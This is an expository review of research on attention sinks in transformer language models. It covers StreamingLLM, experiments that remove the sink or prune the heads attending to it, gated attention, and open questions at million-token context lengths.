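Xiao and colleagues developed StreamingLLM in 2023 for conversations that are too long to keep in memory. With a sliding window of the last 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a 65,000-token book. Keeping the first four tokens of the book plus the last 1,020 lowered perplexity to 5.40.

The content of the four tokens hardly matters. When the researchers replaced them with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60. Other models also got worse without their first tokens, though by very different amounts. These are the perplexities on 400,000 tokens of books, with a total memory of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2 and 2,048 for the others:

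| Model | No first tokens kept | 1 kept | 2 kept | 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Llama-2 needs several of the first tokens, while the other three models need only one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models spread the sink over several tokens when their training texts don't all begin with the same token. To test this, they trained a 160-million-parameter model with the same learnable token at the start of every text, and it needed only that token.

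### Why the failure waits for a long text

The softmax denominator explains what goes wrong, because in many heads the sink's term is by far the largest. Discarding the sink removes that term, so each remaining token's weight grows to

$$w'_j = \frac{w_j}{1 - w_{\text{sink}}}$$

If a head gives the sink 80 percent of its attention, removing the sink makes the other weights five times as large. The head previously added almost nothing to the residual stream, but now adds a full-strength average of the recent tokens it can attend to. In Llama-2-7B, heads attend strongly to the first token in every layer above the bottom two, so removing it affects much of the model at once.

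This failure can't occur in a text shorter than the window, because the model hasn't discarded anything yet. It starts just after token 1,024 with a window of 1,024 tokens and just after token 4,096 with a window of 4,096, so the length at which the model fails depends on the window the engineer chose. The experiment shows that the model needs its sink at token 5,000, but not that it needs the sink any less at token 500.

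A slower method avoids the problem without keeping the first tokens. For every new token, the model reprocesses the recent text from scratch, as if it were a complete document. This works well, probably because whichever token now comes first becomes a new sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* why almost any token can become a sink. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early layers transform it the same way in every text, and one or two of those layers then give it extremely large internal values. In the Llama and Qwen models they tested, at least 98 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary got such values when placed first. The oldest token in an ordinary sliding window doesn't become a sink this way, because the model processed it after other tokens.

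StreamingLLM kept perplexity stable over 4 million tokens, but this doesn't test long-context retrieval because the model keeps only the sink and a window of recent tokens. A passphrase from page 3 is no longer in the window by page 40. StreamingLLM also numbers positions within the window instead of within the whole text, so the model never receives a position beyond those it was trained on. When Llama-2 keeps all earlier tokens in memory, it fails on texts longer than its training length even though the sink is still there.

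### Removing the sink from a short text

Barbero and colleagues removed the sink from texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. They trained small models (about 120 million parameters) on contexts of 2,048 tokens. Some were trained with a special start token always at the beginning of the context, and others with a marker only at the boundaries between documents, which could fall anywhere in the context. The sink rate in the table is the share of heads whose attention to the first token averages more than 30 percent.

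| Training | Marker at the start of the test text | Sink rate (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token always first | Yes | 90.84 | 2.69 |
| Start token always first | No | 0.05 | 7.56 |
| Marker only between documents | Yes | 65.10 | 2.69 |
| Marker only between documents | No | 65.15 | 2.70 |

A loss of 7.56 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,900, compared with 15 for the intact model. So losing the sink can ruin a model's predictions in texts of a few pages, even without a sliding window. The bottom two rows show that deleting a token doesn't always remove the sink. In that model, the first ordinary word becomes the sink instead, and the loss barely changes.

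Some of the damage in the second row may have another cause, since that model was never trained on text without its start token. The losses are averages over all the test texts, so they can't show whether the damage was greater at 2,048 tokens than at 512.

### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much tokens influence each other. Each attention layer mixes information from several tokens into each token's vector. After many layers, or in a very long text, these vectors can become so similar that the model loses the differences between tokens, which the researchers call over-mixing. A head that attends to the sink limits this because it mixes in almost no information from other tokens.

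They derive an upper limit on how much a small change to one token can affect a later token in the last of *L* layers:

$$\text{influence} \leq C^L \sum_{\text{paths}} a_1 a_2 \cdots a_L$$

A path is a route from the changed token to the later one, with one step per layer. Each *a* is the attention weight for one step, summed over the layer's heads, plus a small term when the information stays at the same token. *C* limits how much a single layer can amplify a change. If a path has three steps with weights of 0.1, their product is 0.001. If a sink takes 80 percent of the attention at each step, the weights fall to 0.02 and the product to 0.000008, 125 times smaller. Deeper models have longer paths and longer texts have more of them, so Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks in both cases. The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change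 them.

In a test on Gemma 7B, changing one word in a prompt, for instance "greatest" to "best", had effects that spread much further through the model's internal vectors when the start token was left out. Leaving it out also made the heads' attention smoother, which means more mixing of information between tokens.

In one measurement, they gave Gemma longer and longer prompts asking it to add numbers, and measured how far the tokens' final vectors were from their average. The vectors were more spread out with the start token than without it, and the difference grew with prompt length. This looks like the interaction that a long-context account predicts, but the measure combines the distances of all the tokens without dividing by their number, so the difference would grow with length even if the sink protected every token equally. The measure also covers only the model's internal vectors,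 and a model might still give the right sum when they are closer together.

### Which training lengths produce sinks

Barbero and colleagues also trained models at different context lengths, each on 5 billion tokens in total. Sinks hardly formed at 128 tokens and became much more common at longer lengths before levelling off. The models reached similar losses. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with more than 80 percent of their attention on the first token rises from 46 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78 percent in the 405-billion-parameter model. This fits the prediction about depth, although the larger models also differ in other ways.

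Sun and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about length. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and varied which positions in the text counted towards the training loss. With a range of 1,024 to 4,096, for example, the model still read the text before position 1,024 but wasn't trained to predict it.

| Positions in the training loss | Sink rate (%) | Perplexity |
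|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1 | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3 | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0 | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2 | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8 | 10.0 |

Raising the maximum from 256 to 4,096 tokens hardly changed the sink rate, but leaving out the early positions nearly eliminated sinks. Having fewer positions to learn from can't explain the drop, because the ranges ending at 5,120 and 6,144 contain as many positions as the original 4,096. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads make short-range predictions by letting them ignore distant text when only nearby words matter.

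The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Sinks may form only above a minimum context length, somewhere over 128 tokens in a small model, and then stop becoming more common as the context grows. Training time also matters, since Sun and colleagues found that doubling it from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised the sink rate from 46.0 to 63.3 percent. Barbero's short-context models might therefore have formed more sinks with longer training.

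The long-range models are harder to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' claim that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. Three of the four had far fewer sinks than the original model but predicted text about as well. However, the contexts were a few thousand tokens long, which is short by current standards, and Sun and colleagues measured perplexity here, not retrieval.

### Removing the heads that attend to the sink

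In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) left the first token in place and removed heads that attend to it. They gave each head a sink score, its average attention to the first token while the model answered MMLU exam questions. They then removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a high-scoring head hardly changed MMLU accuracy, while removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects.

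They then removed many high-scoring heads together. The next table gives the share of the intact model's score that remained at a pruning ratio of 12.5 percent. The first column averages eight sets of short multiple-choice questions, and the last three are LongBench tasks.

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | GSM8K mathematics (%) | HotpotQA (%) | Qasper (%) | Summarising reports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
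| Gemma-3-4B | 99 | 67 | 68 | 62 | 52 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99 | 37 | 66 | 84 | 78 |

How much these heads matter may depend less on the length of the prompt than on whether the model has to write its own answer. The mathematics problems are short, but scores on them fell about as much as on the document tasks, or more. Both kinds of task require a written answer, whereas the multiple-choice tests only require the model to rank a few given answers. A small disturbance at each word can add up over a long answer, even when the prompt is short. Llama-3.1-8B lost less, keeping 91 percent of its mathematics score and all of its Qasper score.

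Sok and colleagues also limited every input to a modest 4,096 tokens, and the intact models scored only 0.07 to 0.13 out of 1 on HotpotQA, which leaves little room to measure a loss. On most tasks, removing components with small weights or weak activations did more harm than removing sink heads. This shows that the sink score is a good guide to pruning, but removing random heads would better test whether sink heads are unusually dispensable.

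Heads with similar sink scores can also differ in importance. High scores reliably indicated redundancy in the deeper layers of all three models. Llama-3.1-8B has high-scoring heads in its early layers too, and removing one of them sometimes lowered accuracy.

The sink score is an average over one kind of text, so it can't distinguish a head that is always idle from one that is active only on certain inputs. Retrieval heads attend mostly to the first token when a model hallucinates, and an exam question answered from memory may also give them little to retrieve. The intrusion heads that Kukreja and colleagues studied also attend to the start token when the prompt contains no irrelevant text, but shift to such text when it is present. A retrieval head and an intrusion head could therefore have the same sink score on MMLU, even though removing them would have opposite effects in a long document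 with many distractors. Scoring the heads on the test documents would reduce the risk of confusing the two.

### Training a model without a sink

If heads use the sink to switch themselves off, a model with a proper switch shouldn't need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added such a switch, called a gate. The model computes it from the current token's vector *x* and multiplies it by the head's output:

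$$\text{gated output} = \text{head output} \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-xW}}$$

*W* is a learned matrix, and the fraction always lies between 0 and 1. In the most effective version, every component of a head's output has its own gate. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. Adding gates reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 percent to 4.8 percent, and its share in one layer from 83 percent to 4 percent. The average gate value was 0.116, so the gates blocked most of the heads' output.

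Sun and colleagues repeated this with their own models. Adding a gate to each head lowered the sink rate from 46.0 to 6.4 percent with no change in perplexity. A gate that didn't depend on the input left the rate above 40 percent. They conclude that a sink acts as an improvised gate.

Xiao and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler method, adding 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than one. Their small model with this change still used its first tokens as sinks. Without those tokens, its perplexity on a long book was 29,214, compared with about 18 when it kept the first four.

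The gated model also scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 31.7 for the ungated model. The scores at other lengths suggest a cause other than sinks, although this result is often cited as evidence that sinks harm long-context performance. Qiu and colleagues trained both models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and then, without further training, extended the limit to 128,000 with YaRN, a method that rescales the RoPE frequencies.

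| Context length (tokens) | Ungated, before YaRN | Gated, before YaRN | Ungated, after YaRN | Gated, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.89 | 90.56 | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 8,000 | 85.88 | 87.11 | 71.52 | 80.01 |
| 16,000 | 83.15 | 84.61 | 61.23 | 76.74 |
| 32,000 | 79.50 | 79.77 | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before the extension, the gated model led by 1.7 points at 4,000 tokens and by only 0.3 at 32,000. After it, the lead at 32,000 tokens was 35 points, although the texts were the same length. So most of the advantage comes from handling the altered position encoding better. Qiu and colleagues say that sinks may not hurt performance within the training length. They suggest that the ungated model relies on its sink to regulate attention and that YaRN disrupts this.

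Even that advantage may not come from the missing sink, because a gate changes the model in other ways. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gates to values between 0.5 and 1, the first token still received 45.1 percent of the attention, but the model kept almost half of the improvement in perplexity. They attribute this remaining improvement to the extra non-linear step between the value and output matrices. Extending a model with these restricted gates to 128,000 tokens would show whether the advantage comes from removing the sink or from adding the gate.

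### A resting place or a drain on retrieval

Attention sinks look harmful if one thinks of attention as a fixed budget, because a head that puts half of its attention on a start token has only half left for the needle. On this view, sinks should do more damage in longer texts, where the remaining attention must cover more tokens.

If the other tokens' logits stay the same, an attention sink can weaken a retrieval head's output but can't make the head favour the wrong passage, because softmax scales the attention to all those tokens by the same factor. Suppose a head gives 80 percent of its attention to the sink, 5 percent to the needle and 15 percent to distractors. Without the sink, the needle would get 25 percent and the distractors 75 percent. Both shares rise fivefold, so the distractors still get three times as much attention as the needle.

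A weaker output could still matter if a head finds the right passage but writes too little to affect the answer. The behaviour of retrieval heads during hallucinations is compatible with this, but equally compatible with the heads writing little because they found no match. An experimenter could test this by lowering the sink's logit in the retrieval heads alone, on questions that the model gets wrong. Some answers should become correct if the sink was weakening the output of heads that had found the passage, but the model's output should only become noisier if they had found nothing.

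The most direct evidence that sinks are a resting place for inactive heads comes from discarding the first tokens, because heads that lose their sink start writing unwanted content into the residual stream. Gated training also supports this idea, since heads in gated models are still mostly inactive but no longer use the first token as a sink. The results of Sok and colleagues fit too, at least for heads that are inactive in every kind of text. The best evidence that sinks are a drain is the RULER scores at 128,000 tokens, but those scores depend on a change to the position encoding. Within the models' training length, removing the sink brought no benefit that grew with context length.

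### What is known at a million tokens

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) point out in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that nobody has published measurements of attention sinks at one million tokens. The gated models stop at 128,000 tokens. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, has an advertised window of one million tokens, but only 24 of its 93 layers use gated softmax attention. The other 69 compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. Its developers report benchmark scores but not how much attention the first token receives.

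Ordinary sinks should weaken in very long contexts. By the softmax formula, a sink whose logit is 12 points above that of every other token gets 98 percent of a head's attention among 4,000 tokens, 56 percent among 128,000 and 14 percent among a million. The head would then no longer be properly switched off, unless it had learned a larger margin in training. Low first-token attention at a million tokens could therefore mean that the sink is too weak to switch the head off, rather than that the model no longer needs a sink.

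The experiments by Rizwan and colleagues don't settle whether attention sinks matter mainly in long contexts. They trained models with only about a million parameters on sequences of 96 tokens and tested them on up to 768. In the model with ordinary softmax attention, the first token's share of attention fell from 31.6 to 12.6 percent over that range. The researchers say the sink is getting worse because this share rose from about 30 to 97 times what the token would get if attention were split evenly. But that multiple can grow even if a head's behaviour doesn't change. For a head that always gave the first token half of its attention, it would rise from 48 to 384.

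Adding gates lowered the first token's share of attention from 31.6 to 26.1 percent. This result is inconclusive because the share ranged from 8.9 to 45.5 percent across three training runs of the ungated model. The gates had also barely learned to close, averaging 0.686.

Changing the training task gave a clearer result. When the model had to predict only the final answer instead of every token, the first token's share of attention fell to 4.9 percent. Retrieval accuracy stayed about the same, at 33.3 percent compared with 32.0. This suggests that the sink had not been hurting retrieval, although choosing a value from the text at random would score 25 percent, so the model had little retrieval ability to begin with.

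Rizwan and colleagues have set the criteria for a full-scale test in advance. They will count the sink as removed if the first token receives less than 5 percent of the attention at every length, and as still present if it receives more than 20 percent at any length. They include short texts because the first token's share can fall in a long text simply because attention is spread over more tokens. The retrieval part of the test would take a lot of compute, since measuring accuracy at eleven needle depths to within 7 points would require the model to process about 2.2 billion tokens at the million-token length alone.
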